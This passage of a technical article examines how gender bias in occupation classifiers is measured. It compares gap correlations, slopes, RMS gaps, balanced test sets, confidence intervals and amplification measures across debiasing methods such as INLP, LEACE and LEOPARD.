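| **Gap correlation** | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| **RMS gap** | 11.0 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| **Average gap** | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Halving every gap is an improvement, but the correlation stays at 0.88 because the numerator and denominator of its formula both halve. Lowering women's TPR by five points in every occupation is worse for women, but it also leaves the correlation unchanged, because the formula uses each gap's distance from the average gap, and the average falls by the same five points.

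The "unrelated" classifier has the largest gaps in the table but a correlation of zero, so ranking the classifiers by how close their correlations are to zero would put it first.

The overcorrected classifier slightly favours whichever gender is rarer in an occupation, and its largest gap is three points. The original favours the more common gender, and its RMS gap is five times as large. Yet their correlations are equally far from zero, so the two classifiers are equally biased under Orgad and Belinkov's interpretation, which treats a strong correlation in either direction as a sign of more learned bias.

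Overcorrection also happens with real biographies, at least in individual occupations. *PEFTDebias* (2023) tests a method that trains a small number of extra parameters on gender-swapped text. The gap shrank for surgeons, comedians, dietitians and interior designers, hardly changed for rappers and psychologists, and reversed for poets and accountants. The paper attributes the reversals to a shortage of examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, since rappers are the rarest occupation in the full dataset and their gap did not reverse.

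### The slope

A more informative number is the slope of the straight line that best fits the dots, which gives the change in the gap for each extra point in the share of women. It is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of two spreads:

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{SD of the gaps}}{\text{SD of the shares}}$$

SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. The original classifier above has a slope of 0.34, so an occupation whose share of women is 10 points higher has a gap about 3.4 points higher. Halving the gaps halves the slope to 0.17.

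Papers on debiasing rarely publish the slope, but readers can estimate it by multiplying the correlation by the RMS gap and dividing by the standard deviation of the shares. This works if the average gap is close to zero, because the RMS gap is then nearly the same as the standard deviation of the gaps. The standard deviation of the shares, calculated from the list that Orgad and Belinkov print, is 25.3 points. For *LEACE*, the estimated slope is 0.867 × 19.8 / 25.3, or 0.68, before erasure and 0.392 × 8.4 / 25.3, or 0.13, afterwards. The slope fell by about 81%, while the correlation fell by 55%. If the average gap were five points before erasure, after it or both times, the fall in the slope would still be between 80% and 85%.

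The table below shows the same calculation for INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues), LEOPARD (Saillenfest and Lemberger) and R-LACE (*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, 2022). R-LACE searches for a single direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from predicting gender, then retrains the final layer. All four rows use BERT vectors. The last column gives the typical distance of the dots from the line, in points.

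| Method | Gap correlation | Change in gap per 10 points of share | Scatter around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.87 → 0.39 (−55%) | 6.8 → 1.3 (−81%) | 9.9 → 7.7 |
| INLP | 0.88 → 0.47 (−47%) | 6.4 → 1.8 (−73%) | 8.6 → 8.4 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 0.81 → 0.68 (−16%) | 4.7 → 2.9 (−37%) | 8.4 → 8.0 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 0.84 → 0.13 (−85%) | 5.2 → 0.5 (−89%) | 8.5 → 10.5 |

In every row the slope fell by more than the correlation. The correlation depends on how steep the line is relative to the total spread of the gaps, which also shrinks as the line flattens. So the usual measure understates how much these methods weakened the link with the share of women. It also hides the remaining scatter, which hardly changed with INLP and R-LACE and grew with LEOPARD, perhaps because the classifier had become less accurate. Some of this scatter is chance, but the rest consists of real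 differences in how often the classifier recognises women and men.

The LEACE row describes the classifier before refitting. If refitting restored both the correlation and most of the RMS gap, the slope would be only a fifth lower than at the start.

A correlation can fall while the slope stays the same. If the dots of the original classifier in the first table lay three times as far from the line, the correlation would drop from 0.88 to 0.52 and the RMS gap would rise from 11 to 18 points. The classifier's bias would be more erratic across occupations, but on average it would still rise just as steeply with the share of women.

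### Three numbers instead of one

The slope, like the correlation, is unaffected by a constant shift in the gaps, so it should be reported with a second number that gives the height of the line. This is usually the intercept, the predicted gap in an occupation with no women, but the predicted gap in an evenly split occupation is easier to interpret. For the original classifier, that gap is zero. Lowering women's TPR by five points makes it −5 and moves the point where the line crosses zero from 50% women to about 65%. In an occupation that is 60% women, the line then predicts that the classifier recognises women less often than men, even though women are the majority.

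The RMS gap also reflects the scatter around the fitted line, which neither the slope nor the intercept measures. Romanov and colleagues also report the largest single gap, for readers who care about the worst case. Anyone who knows the shares of women can calculate the correlation from the slope, the intercept and the RMS gap, so publishing these three loses no information. De-Arteaga and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept in 2019 for their ten-round simulation, but later papers adopted the correlation.

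### A test set that reverses the sign

The problems so far concern one kind of gap measured on one group of people. Measuring a different kind of gap or a different group can change the results even when the classifier stays the same.

*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) compares TPR gaps with precision gaps (women's precision minus men's). After the researchers removed explicit gender words, the TPR gaps for surgeons and physicians moved in women's favour, while the precision gaps moved in men's favour. The classifier now labelled more women as surgeons and physicians, so it found more of the women who did these jobs, but a smaller fraction of the labels it gave women were correct.

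Orgad and Belinkov trained RoBERTa on the unbalanced biographies and tested the same classifier on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, one subsampled and one oversampled. They correlated each kind of gap with the share of women in the training data.

| | Original test set | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, TPR gaps | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
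| Correlation, false positive rate gaps | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Correlation, precision gaps | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Sum of TPR gaps, ignoring signs | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Sum of precision gaps, ignoring signs | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |

The precision correlation went from strongly positive to strongly negative, but the TPR correlation barely changed. An invented example with nurses and physicians shows why. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and mislabels 6% of female physicians and 2% of male physicians as nurses. These four rates stay the same throughout.

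The original test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses and 500 physicians of each gender. The classifier labels 810 female nurses and 30 female physicians as nurses, so its precision for women is 810 / 840, or 96.4%. For men it labels 80 nurses and 10 physicians as nurses, a precision of 88.9%, so the precision gap is +7.5 points. The classifier is more likely to label a woman as a nurse than a man in the same occupation, but that label is usually correct for women because most of the women in this test set are nurses.

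Subsampling then discards 800 of the 900 female nurses and leaves everyone else in place. The classifier correctly labels only 90 female nurses but still mislabels 30 female physicians as nurses. Precision for women drops to 75% because the same number of errors is now set against fewer correct labels. Men's precision stays at 88.9%, so the gap becomes −13.9 points.

Oversampling reverses the gap by raising men's precision instead of lowering women's. It repeats each male nurse nine times, so the classifier correctly labels 720 men and still mislabels 10. Men's precision rises to 98.6%, while women's stays at 96.4%. The resulting gap of −2.2 points is smaller than with subsampling. In the real experiment, the sum of precision gaps was also smaller with oversampling.

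In an occupation dominated by men, the same steps turn a negative precision gap into a positive one. With both ends of the plot reversed, the line slopes downwards. The TPR gap in the example is +10 points throughout, because the classifier correctly identifies 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, regardless of how many there are of each.

Other measures also depended on the test set. One of them, *sufficiency*, compares the true occupations of women and men who receive the same label, and a higher score means more bias. The score was 1.94 on the original test set, 0.74 after oversampling and 9.15 after subsampling. Balancing the test set could therefore appear to cut the bias by more than half or multiply it nearly fivefold, depending on the method.

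Orgad and colleagues' other 2022 paper has an earlier result that does not fit, a precision correlation of +0.40 for the same kind of model on a subsampled test set. They probably calculated precision differently there, because the paper's precision gaps add up to only 0.015 over all the occupations. That is an average of a twentieth of a percentage point, far too small for ordinary precision gaps on this task. The TPR gaps in the two papers agree closely.

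Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because data for measuring a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. That makes sense for studying what the classifier has learned. But a recruiter searches among real candidates, who are not balanced, and in the example would find that 96% of the women labelled as nurses are nurses. A balanced test set also removes the base rates needed to tell whether the classifier's output reflects or amplifies them.

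### Training data, test data or labour statistics

In the original dataset, the choice between the training set and the test set hardly matters for the shares of women. Women are 14.8% of all surgeons in the dataset and 14.6% of those in the test set. But balancing the data makes every share 50%, which leaves the correlation undefined because its formula divides by zero. Orgad and colleagues therefore use the shares in the training set before balancing.

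The result can change when the share of women comes from labour statistics. Orgad and colleagues found that models whose vectors made gender easier to extract tended to have higher gap correlations after their final layer was retrained, with ease of extraction accounting for about 30% of the variation. When they repeated the analysis with US labour statistics, leaving out six occupations that they couldn't match, the relationship disappeared. With false positive rates it became negative. They conclude that correlation-based measures are less reliable because they depend so heavily on the choice of statistics. This evidence is indirect, since the analysis concerns how the correlation relates to another measure, and leaving out a fifth of the occupations could also have changed the result.

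The size of a measured bias depends on which job category in the labour statistics researchers use as the baseline. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, finds that 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners are women. In official figures, women make up 46% of cleaners but 29% of the narrower category of janitors. The generated images underrepresent women against both baselines, by at least 26 points against the first and by 9 to 21 points against the second.

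Training text can differ from the labour market in ways that are hard to sum up in one number. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined about 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune the language model OLMo 3. Overall, words for women were slightly more common than words for men, with a surplus of 7.7%. But when they labelled the gender associated with each mention of 15 occupations, most of the occupations leaned male. They compared the model's choices of gender with labour statistics, and separately searched the fine-tuning data for the source of those choices.

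That division of labour would suit occupation classifiers too, but applying the theorem about compounding also requires the shares of women among the people the classifier assesses.

### Professors and rappers

The dataset has 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, but each occupation gets one dot. A one-point gap affects about 530 female professors and one or two female rappers, but the RMS gap weights both occupations equally.

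The correlation weights occupations even less evenly. Professors are 45.1% women, close to the 45.3% average over the 28 occupations. Their gap is multiplied by this near-zero distance from the average, so it adds almost nothing to the top of the formula. It still adds to the bottom, which contains the spread of the gaps, so a larger gap for professors can lower the correlation. In the first table, tripling the original classifier's gap in the evenly split occupation, from +10 to +30 points, cuts the correlation from 0.88 to 0.59, while the slope stays at 0.34. Rappers, at 9.7% women, are far from the average, so their gap has a large effect on the fitted line.

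One reason to count each occupation once is that compounding happens within an occupation, so even a small one, such as rapper, can become more lopsided. If every person counted equally, professors alone would make up 30% of the total, and the most lopsided occupations would have little influence. But someone who wants to know how many women a classifier overlooks should weight the gaps by the number of women in each occupation.

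### What the RMS gap leaves out

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports an RMS gap for Llama 3.1 but no correlation. The model predicts the right occupation for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, but we can't tell from these figures which occupations account for the difference. It could come from nursing and modelling, where higher accuracy for women would deepen the existing imbalance, or from surgery and software, where it would counteract the imbalance.

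The correlation does separate these cases. Reversing the sign of every gap in the first column of the table changes the correlation from 0.88 to −0.88 but leaves the RMS gap at 11.0 points. The original classifier tends to favour the gender that already dominates an occupation, while the reversed one tends to favour the other gender. The slope has the same sign as the correlation and also measures the size of the effect, so it is the better single number for De-Arteaga and colleagues' original concern.

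## How precise is a correlation over 28 occupations?

A gap correlation is an estimate, and an estimate from 28 points is imprecise. De-Arteaga and colleagues printed theirs without margins of error, but a reader can work out approximate ones with *Fisher's transformation*. It converts a correlation *r* to a scale on which the error is about the same size everywhere:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

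Here *n* is the number of occupations, 28, so the standard error of z is 1/√(28 − 3), or 0.2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of z. For BERT before INLP, r is 0.883 and z is 1.389. The interval for z runs from 0.997 to 1.781, which converts back to correlations from 0.76 to 0.94.

| Method and classifier | Before debiasing | 95% interval | After debiasing | 95% interval |
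|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, bag of words | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.87 |
| INLP, BERT | 0.883 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.470 | 0.12 to 0.72 |
| LEACE, BERT | 0.867 | 0.73 to 0.94 | 0.392 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| LEOPARD, BERT, 50 dimensions | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.008 | −0.37 to 0.38 |

Before debiasing, even the low ends of the intervals are strong correlations. Afterwards the intervals are much wider, because weak correlations are harder to estimate precisely. The correlation after LEACE could be close to zero or not far below the correlation after scrubbing. The results for INLP and LEACE are too close to rank the two methods. LEOPARD seems to have removed the correlation, but a true correlation of 0.35 in either direction would also fit the data.

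The formula assumes that the occupations are a random draw from a larger set and that gaps and shares are both normally distributed. Neither assumption holds, because the dataset contains only the most frequent job titles and none of them has a share of women between 63% and 80%. Someone who cares only about these 28 occupations can ignore the error from choosing them, but the correlation still depends on chance in who is in the test set and how the training went.

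### The same people before and after

On Fisher's scale, scrubbing lowered the bag-of-words correlation by 0.306. If the two values came from separate sets of occupations, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.283. The fall is barely larger than that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time. The falls for word embeddings and the neural network are 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors. The falls for INLP and LEACE are more than three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

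The comparison uses the same people in the same 28 occupations before and after scrubbing. If the female surgeons in the test set have unusual biographies, the classifier will probably miss many of them both times, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference. The test for separate samples therefore overstates the error in the difference.

The size of the overstatement depends on how closely the gaps before scrubbing match those after. A formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable, here the share of women, can take this into account. If the two sets of gaps have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, chance would produce a fall as large as the one for the bag of words about 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their correlation is 0.9. De-Arteaga and colleagues publish the gaps only as dots on plots, so it is hard to tell which value is closer.

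A *paired bootstrap* would estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the correlations before and after debiasing. The researcher draws a new test set at random from the people in the real one, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. Each person keeps both predictions, the one before debiasing and the one after. The researcher computes the two correlations and their difference, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Drawing women and men separately within each occupation keeps the shares of women fixed. The procedure needs only the saved predictions, so the classifier doesn't have to be retrained.

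### Training the classifier again

The bootstrap doesn't account for random variation in training. Orgad and colleagues captured some of this variation by running each version of RoBERTa ten times, though each run also used a new split of the data. The standard deviation of the correlation across runs was 0.071 for the ordinary model, 0.068 for the scrubbed one and 0.114 for the subsampled one.

They report that scrubbing lowers the average correlation from 0.763 to 0.704, a statistically significant drop. But runs vary so much that a team that trained only one model with scrubbing and one without could easily miss it. The scrubbed model would have the higher correlation about 27% of the time. For subsampling, which lowered the average to 0.319, that would happen about once in 2,000 tries.

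Low correlations vary most from run to run. When the researchers trained only a final layer on subsampled biographies, the correlation averaged 0.158 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.156. A single run could plausibly have given a correlation of zero or 0.3.

### Thirty-four women

Some of the 28 dots are much less certain than others. The standard error of a TPR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{\text{number of people}}}$$

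*Balancing the Scales* reports 136 female rappers in the full dataset, so a test set with a quarter of the biographies has about 34. If the classifier recognises 70% of them, women's TPR has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 55% to 85%.

| Occupation | Share of women | Smaller gender in the test set | Standard error of its TPR, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 9.7% | 34 women | 7.9 |
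| DJ | 14.2% | 53 women | 6.3 |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | 493 women | 2.1 |
| Professor | 45.1% | 13,323 women | 0.4 |
| Paralegal | 84.9% | 67 men | 5.6 |
| Nurse | 90.8% | 434 men | 2.2 |
| Dietitian | 92.8% | 72 men | 5.4 |

The smallest gender groups are in occupations that are both rare and dominated by one gender. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists 928 personal trainers and 911 rappers in its training set, but the trainers include 423 women and the rappers only 88. The classifier is therefore both trained and tested on few female rappers.

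These uncertain dots also lie at the ends of the axis, where they have the most influence on the fitted line. An error of 10 points in the gap for dietitians changes the line's slope by 0.27 points for every 10 points in the share of women, about a fifth of the slope that remained after LEACE.

Dietitians, paralegals, yoga teachers and interior designers together account for 37% of the variance in the share of women across occupations. The test set has 64 to 72 men in each of these four occupations, so the upper end of the fitted line depends heavily on fewer than 300 men.

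Balancing the test set by subsampling, as Orgad and colleagues did, reduces precision further. It cuts the number of male rappers from about 318 to 34 and raises the standard error of the rapper gap from 8.3 points to 11.1.

Rare occupations can also distort the correlation without any sampling error. *Balancing the Scales* tests classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for right answers. Two of its algorithms never recognised anyone in two of the rarest occupations, so the TPRs for women and men were both zero, and so was the gap. If such occupations have the highest or lowest shares of women, the correlation can fall because the classifier no longer recognises anyone in them.

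### Gaps that change sign

*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* tests how steady the gaps are when data are scarce. Jourdan, Risser and their co-authors drew 50 random samples from the 2019 dataset at each of four sizes: 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. Every sample had the same mix of occupations and genders as the full dataset. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest.

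In most of the smaller samples, the classifier recognised women less often than men among surgeons and more often among physicians. In some, the gap went the other way. A company with one such sample could conclude that its classifier favoured female surgeons, although most samples of that size would show the opposite.

This is unsurprising, because a sample of 10,000 contains about 51 female surgeons, of whom 15 end up in the test set. Even if the true gap were −16.5 points, as it was for the bag of words in 2019, about one sample in nine would show a positive gap by chance. Differences in training add to this variation.

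The results varied less with more data, but some groups were still too small. To compare the variation across all four sample sizes, the researchers dropped 15 of the 28 occupations, because in at least one sample the classifier had not predicted them for both genders. Even with 120,000 biographies, they left out paralegals, DJs and rappers because these had too few predictions. A correlation over the remaining occupations would leave out some of those with the most uneven gender split.

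For small samples they recommend demographic parity, which compares the share of all women who get a label with the share of all men who do, because it varied much less. This is partly because the shares themselves are small, since only a few per cent of people get the label "surgeon". Demographic parity also measures something different from the TPR gap.

### Noise lowers the correlation

Sampling error does more than make the correlation uncertain. On average it also pulls it towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*. The measured gaps are the true gaps plus noise, and the noise adds to their spread without following the share of women. If *s* stands for a standard deviation, then approximately

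$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{s_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{true}}^2 + s_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

Debiasing shrinks the true gaps, but the test set is no larger than before, so the noise stays about the same. Suppose the true correlation is 0.90 both before and after debiasing, and the noise is 0.04, or 4 points. If the true gaps have a spread of 0.18 before debiasing, the measured correlation is about 0.88. If debiasing then reduces the spread to 0.07, the measured correlation falls to about 0.78, even though the true gaps follow the share of women as closely as before.

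Noise of four points is realistic, since the dataset's counts imply about 3.8 if the classifier correctly classifies 70% of people. But this much noise would not by itself explain the reported falls in correlation. Noise could lower INLP's correlation from 0.883 to 0.470 with no change in the true correlation only if the noise were about 8 points and the true correlation were 0.99. LEACE's fall would also require nearly 8 points of noise. Correcting for the expected attenuation raises the final correlation from 0.47 to about 0.51 for INLP and from 0.39 to about 0.44 for LEACE, so most of the fall remains.

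Noise in the gaps pulls the correlation towards zero, but it doesn't do this to the slope of the fitted line, because the error is only vertical. It does make the slope less certain.

### Noise raises the RMS gap

The RMS gap has the opposite problem, because random error makes it too high on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows this for common summaries of how unequally a model treats different groups. Random errors in the groups' results can be positive or negative, but squaring them or taking absolute values makes them all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true success rate of 80% in every group, the measured rates would still have a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points.

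For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it, setting any negative result to zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, including to compare the results of different medical studies.

The same subtraction works for the squared RMS gap. After INLP, the RMS gap for BERT was 9.5 points, or about 90 when squared. Subtracting the roughly 15 due to noise and taking the square root gives 8.7 points. The same correction lowers the gap before INLP only from 18.4 to 18.0 points. With both gaps corrected, the reduction is about 52%, instead of the 48% that the published figures imply. Sampling error makes a debiasing method look slightly less effective when measured by the RMS gap and slightly more effective when measured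 by the correlation.

Lum and colleagues also found that an ordinary bootstrap fails for such summaries, because the test set already contains random error and resampling people from it adds roughly the same amount again. In 1,000 simulated datasets where all groups had the same true rate, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance, even after one layer of error was subtracted. With both layers subtracted, over 99% did. When the true rates differed, 10% to 15% of the intervals contained the true variance without correction, 60% to 68% with one layer subtracted, and 93% to 95% with both.

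Correcting the intervals can change the conclusion. A model was trained on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its TPRs were compared across racial and age groups. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR, but the corrected ones included zero.

A paired bootstrap of the gap correlation would need similar care, because resampling adds noise that weakens the correlation a second time. For BERT after INLP, the bootstrap correlations would centre on about 0.44 instead of 0.47. This would change the size of the fall only slightly, but the effect would be larger with a smaller test set.

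### Occupations that share their errors

Fisher's formula also assumes that the 28 points are independent, but the classifier's errors link them. When it mislabels a surgeon, it often chooses "physician". If retraining makes it slightly more likely to label women as physicians, it will correctly label more of the female physicians and fewer of the female surgeons, which moves the two occupations' points in opposite directions.

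De-Arteaga and colleagues found such links by swapping gender words. They linked paralegals and attorneys (85% and 38% women), interior designers and architects (81% and 24%), and rappers and models (10% and 83%). When a classifier uses gender to tell such a pair apart, it tends to raise the dot further right on the plot and lower the one further left. Both movements strengthen the correlation, though they have a single cause.

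The 28 occupations therefore provide fewer than 28 independent pieces of evidence, though nobody knows how many fewer. If they were worth only 14 separate points, the interval after INLP would widen from [0.12, 0.72] to [−0.08, 0.80]. The interval before INLP would be [0.66, 0.96], so the original pattern would still be clear. Whether a particular rapper has an unusual biography is unrelated to the biographies of people who work as models, so the dependence between occupations comes more from the classifier's learned boundaries than from the sampling of people. Repeated training, as in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, captures some of this effect.

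### From occupations to people

However precise the correlation is, it describes occupations, not individuals. The 2019 bag-of-words classifier had a large gap against female surgeons but still labeled most of them correctly, and swapping the gender words left its prediction unchanged for almost 95% of the test set. If the classifier mislabeled a particular female surgeon, the plot doesn't show that the word "she" was the reason. Her biography might have been short, or mostly about teaching.

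Gender can affect individual predictions even when an occupation's gap is small. Suppose an occupation has 100 women in the test set, and gender words make the classifier mislabel ten of them but correctly label ten others it would have gotten wrong. Women's TPR is the same as if the classifier had ignored those words, but 20 women got a different label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no gap, and they note that using gender information does not necessarily produce a gap. Finding out whether gender affected a particular person's label would require changing the gender clues in their biography and running the classifier again.

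## How can amplification be measured directly?

A recruiter who asks for surgeons gets a list that includes people the classifier has wrongly labelled as surgeons, and TPRs leave those people out. Whether the classifier amplifies base rates therefore depends on both the TPR and the precision (the fraction of labels that are correct) for each gender.

If a classifier correctly recognises 20 women and its precision for women is 57%, it must have assigned 20 / 0.57, or 35, women to the occupation. In an occupation with N members, the number of women assigned is N × π × TPR(women) / precision(women). The number of men follows in the same way from 1 − π and the men's rates. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a person on the list is a woman:

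$$\frac{\pi_{\text{out}}}{1-\pi_{\text{out}}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}/\text{precision}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}/\text{precision}_{\text{men}}}$$

Here π_out is the share of women among everyone assigned to the occupation. For each gender, TPR divided by precision is the number of people assigned to the occupation divided by the number who have it. If 40 women have the occupation and the classifier assigns 35 women to it, the ratio is 0.875. The output reflects the base rate when the ratio is the same for both genders, and it amplifies an imbalance when the ratio is lower for the gender with fewer people in the occupation.

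Without the two precisions, this is the 2019 theorem about compounding. The precisions matter because a low precision for women raises their share of the list, whereas a low TPR for women lowers it.

### A large gap without amplification

The two effects can cancel exactly, as in this invented occupation.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the occupation | 40 | 160 | 20% |
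| Correctly recognised | 20 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Wrongly added | 15 | 20 | 42.9% |
| Everyone assigned | 35 | 140 | 20% |
| TPR | 50% | 75% | |
| Precision | 57.1% | 85.7% | |

The gap is −25 points, larger than the gap for surgeons in 2019, and the classifier compounds the imbalance. But it does not amplify the imbalance, because women make up 20% of both the occupation and the list.

This doesn't help the women the classifier overlooks. It misses half of the women in the occupation but only a quarter of the men. If it found women at the same rate as men, it would have found 30 of them, so ten women lose a chance. The 15 women listed in their place do a different job. After interviews remove the people listed by mistake, 14% of the remaining candidates are women.

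The classifier may also harm the women it labels correctly. Of the people it lists, 86% of the men and 57% of the women have the right occupation, so a recruiter who notices the gap may start to distrust the label for women. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses this difference in precision to measure how much the meaning of a yes-or-no label differs between groups.

Something similar probably happens with real biographies. On Orgad and Belinkov's original test set, the TPR gaps and the precision gaps both rose with the share of women, so in occupations with few women, the classifier tended to have lower TPR and precision for women than for men. Ignoring signs, the TPR gaps averaged 8.4 points and the precision gaps 6.7. Suppose women are 15% of an occupation, men's TPR and precision are both 80%, and women's are lower by those averages. Women would then make up 13.6%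 of the people correctly assigned to the occupation, but 14.7% of everyone assigned to it. This calculation is rough because the averages hide differences between occupations, but it suggests that the classifier's output was much closer to the base rates than the TPR gaps alone imply.

### The 2017 measure

Image researchers measured amplification directly before the biographies dataset existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models to label photographs with an activity and the gender of the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but only 16% of the people the model labelled as cooking in new ones.

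Their measure averages such changes. Let b\*(o, g) be gender g's share of activity o in the training data, and b̃(o, g) its share in the model's labels. Then

$$\text{mean amplification} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

where |O| is the number of activities and |G| the number of genders. With two genders, the condition under the sum picks out whichever has more than half of an activity. The average was 5 points for activities, and 7.2 for those in which one gender had over 70%. A second model, which labelled objects, had an average of 3.6 points. The researchers then adjusted the predictions jointly, aiming to keep each gender ratio within 5 points of the training ratio. This cut the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

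The measure is zero for the invented occupation, since men are 80% of both the occupation and the list. Unlike TPRs, it doesn't require knowing which labels are correct, provided that the new cases resemble the training data.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in an earlier measure of amplification. One is that the measure links a category to whichever gender makes up more than half of it, regardless of the mix in the whole dataset. In one set of photographs, 56% of the people shown with an oven were men, so the measure treated ovens as male. But men made up 71% of all the people in the set, so ovens were more typical of women. The model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, and the measure recorded this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

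When a model predicts gender as well as the activity or object, the measure also mixes errors in the two predictions. For example, men's share of people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected too few keyboards in men's photographs, so the rise came from predicting "man" too often when a keyboard was present.

The cut-off for predicting "man" also affects measured amplification. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Moving the cut-off until the two shares matched lowered the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the 2017 remedy had lowered it only to 0.021.

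Another of their objections is less convincing for occupations. A dataset might have 50 men, 40 of them surgeons, and 50 women, 10 of them surgeons. If a classifier's only mistake is to miss all ten female surgeons, men's share of predicted surgeons rises from 80% to 100%. If another's only mistake is to label the ten other men as surgeons, the share rises to 83.3%. Wang and Russakovsky object to this difference because they think the two classifiers amplify bias equally. But a recruiter would surely see a difference, because the first classifier's list of surgeons contains no women.

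### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky's own measure has two versions. If A stands for gender, T for the task (here the occupation) and a hat for a prediction, they are

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\left[P(\hat T_t \mid A_a) - P(T_t \mid A_a)\right]$$

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{T\to A} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\left[P(\hat A_a \mid T_t) - P(A_a \mid T_t)\right]$$

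The sign *s* is +1 if gender and occupation occur together more often than by chance, and −1 otherwise. The first version measures how gender influences the predicted task, and the second how the task influences the predicted gender. In a test of this distinction, masking the people in photographs to make their gender less visible nearly doubled the 2017 score, from 0.010 to 0.019. The new measures explain this increase. The influence of gender on the task fell, but the influence of the task on gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to guess gender from the surroundings.

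An occupation classifier doesn't predict gender, so only the first version applies, but the change of baseline still matters. In the biographies, women are 49% to 50% of physicians, journalists and poets, but only 46.3% of everyone. The 2017 measure would count these occupations as male and the 2021 measure would count them as female. Labelling more women as physicians would therefore reduce bias under the 2017 measure and amplify it under the 2021 measure.

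Applying the directional measure to the invented occupation requires knowing how many people are outside it. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men. 4% of the women and 16% of the men actually have the occupation, and the classifier assigns it to 3.5% and 14%. The gap between men and women falls from 12 points to 10.5, and averaging over the two genders halves the change, so the score is −0.0075. By this measure the classifier slightly reduces the bias, although women make up 20% of both the people who have the occupation and the people the classifier assigns to it.

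The reason is that the classifier assigns 175 people to an occupation with 200 members. Both rates fall by an eighth, and so does the difference between them. A formula in *BRIDGE the Gap* shows where the reduction comes from. It splits men's change in lead (without the halving) into

$$\left[\text{added}_{\text{men}} - \text{added}_{\text{women}}\right] + \left[\text{missed}_{\text{women}} - \text{missed}_{\text{men}}\right]$$

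with each term a fraction of everyone of that gender. The people wrongly added contribute 2.0 − 1.5, or +0.5 points. The people missed contribute 2.0 − 4.0, or −2.0 points, because the classifier misses 40 men and only 20 women. It misses women at twice the men's rate, but that disappears when the denominator is all women instead of the women in the occupation.

Using ratios avoids the effect of assigning too few people. The women's rate is a quarter of the men's in both the data (4% against 16%) and the predictions (3.5% against 14%), so the ratio is unchanged. This *disparate impact ratio* always agrees with the odds formula, because the ratio and the odds change by the same factor. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies it to records from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. A simple statistical model trained on the records amplified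 their racial disparity by 20.58%. The paper infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies the disparity by at least as much, because such models predict better than COMPAS does. But Wang and Russakovsky had measured COMPAS's own predictions with their difference-based formula and found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off.

### Cancelling, balanced data and other baselines

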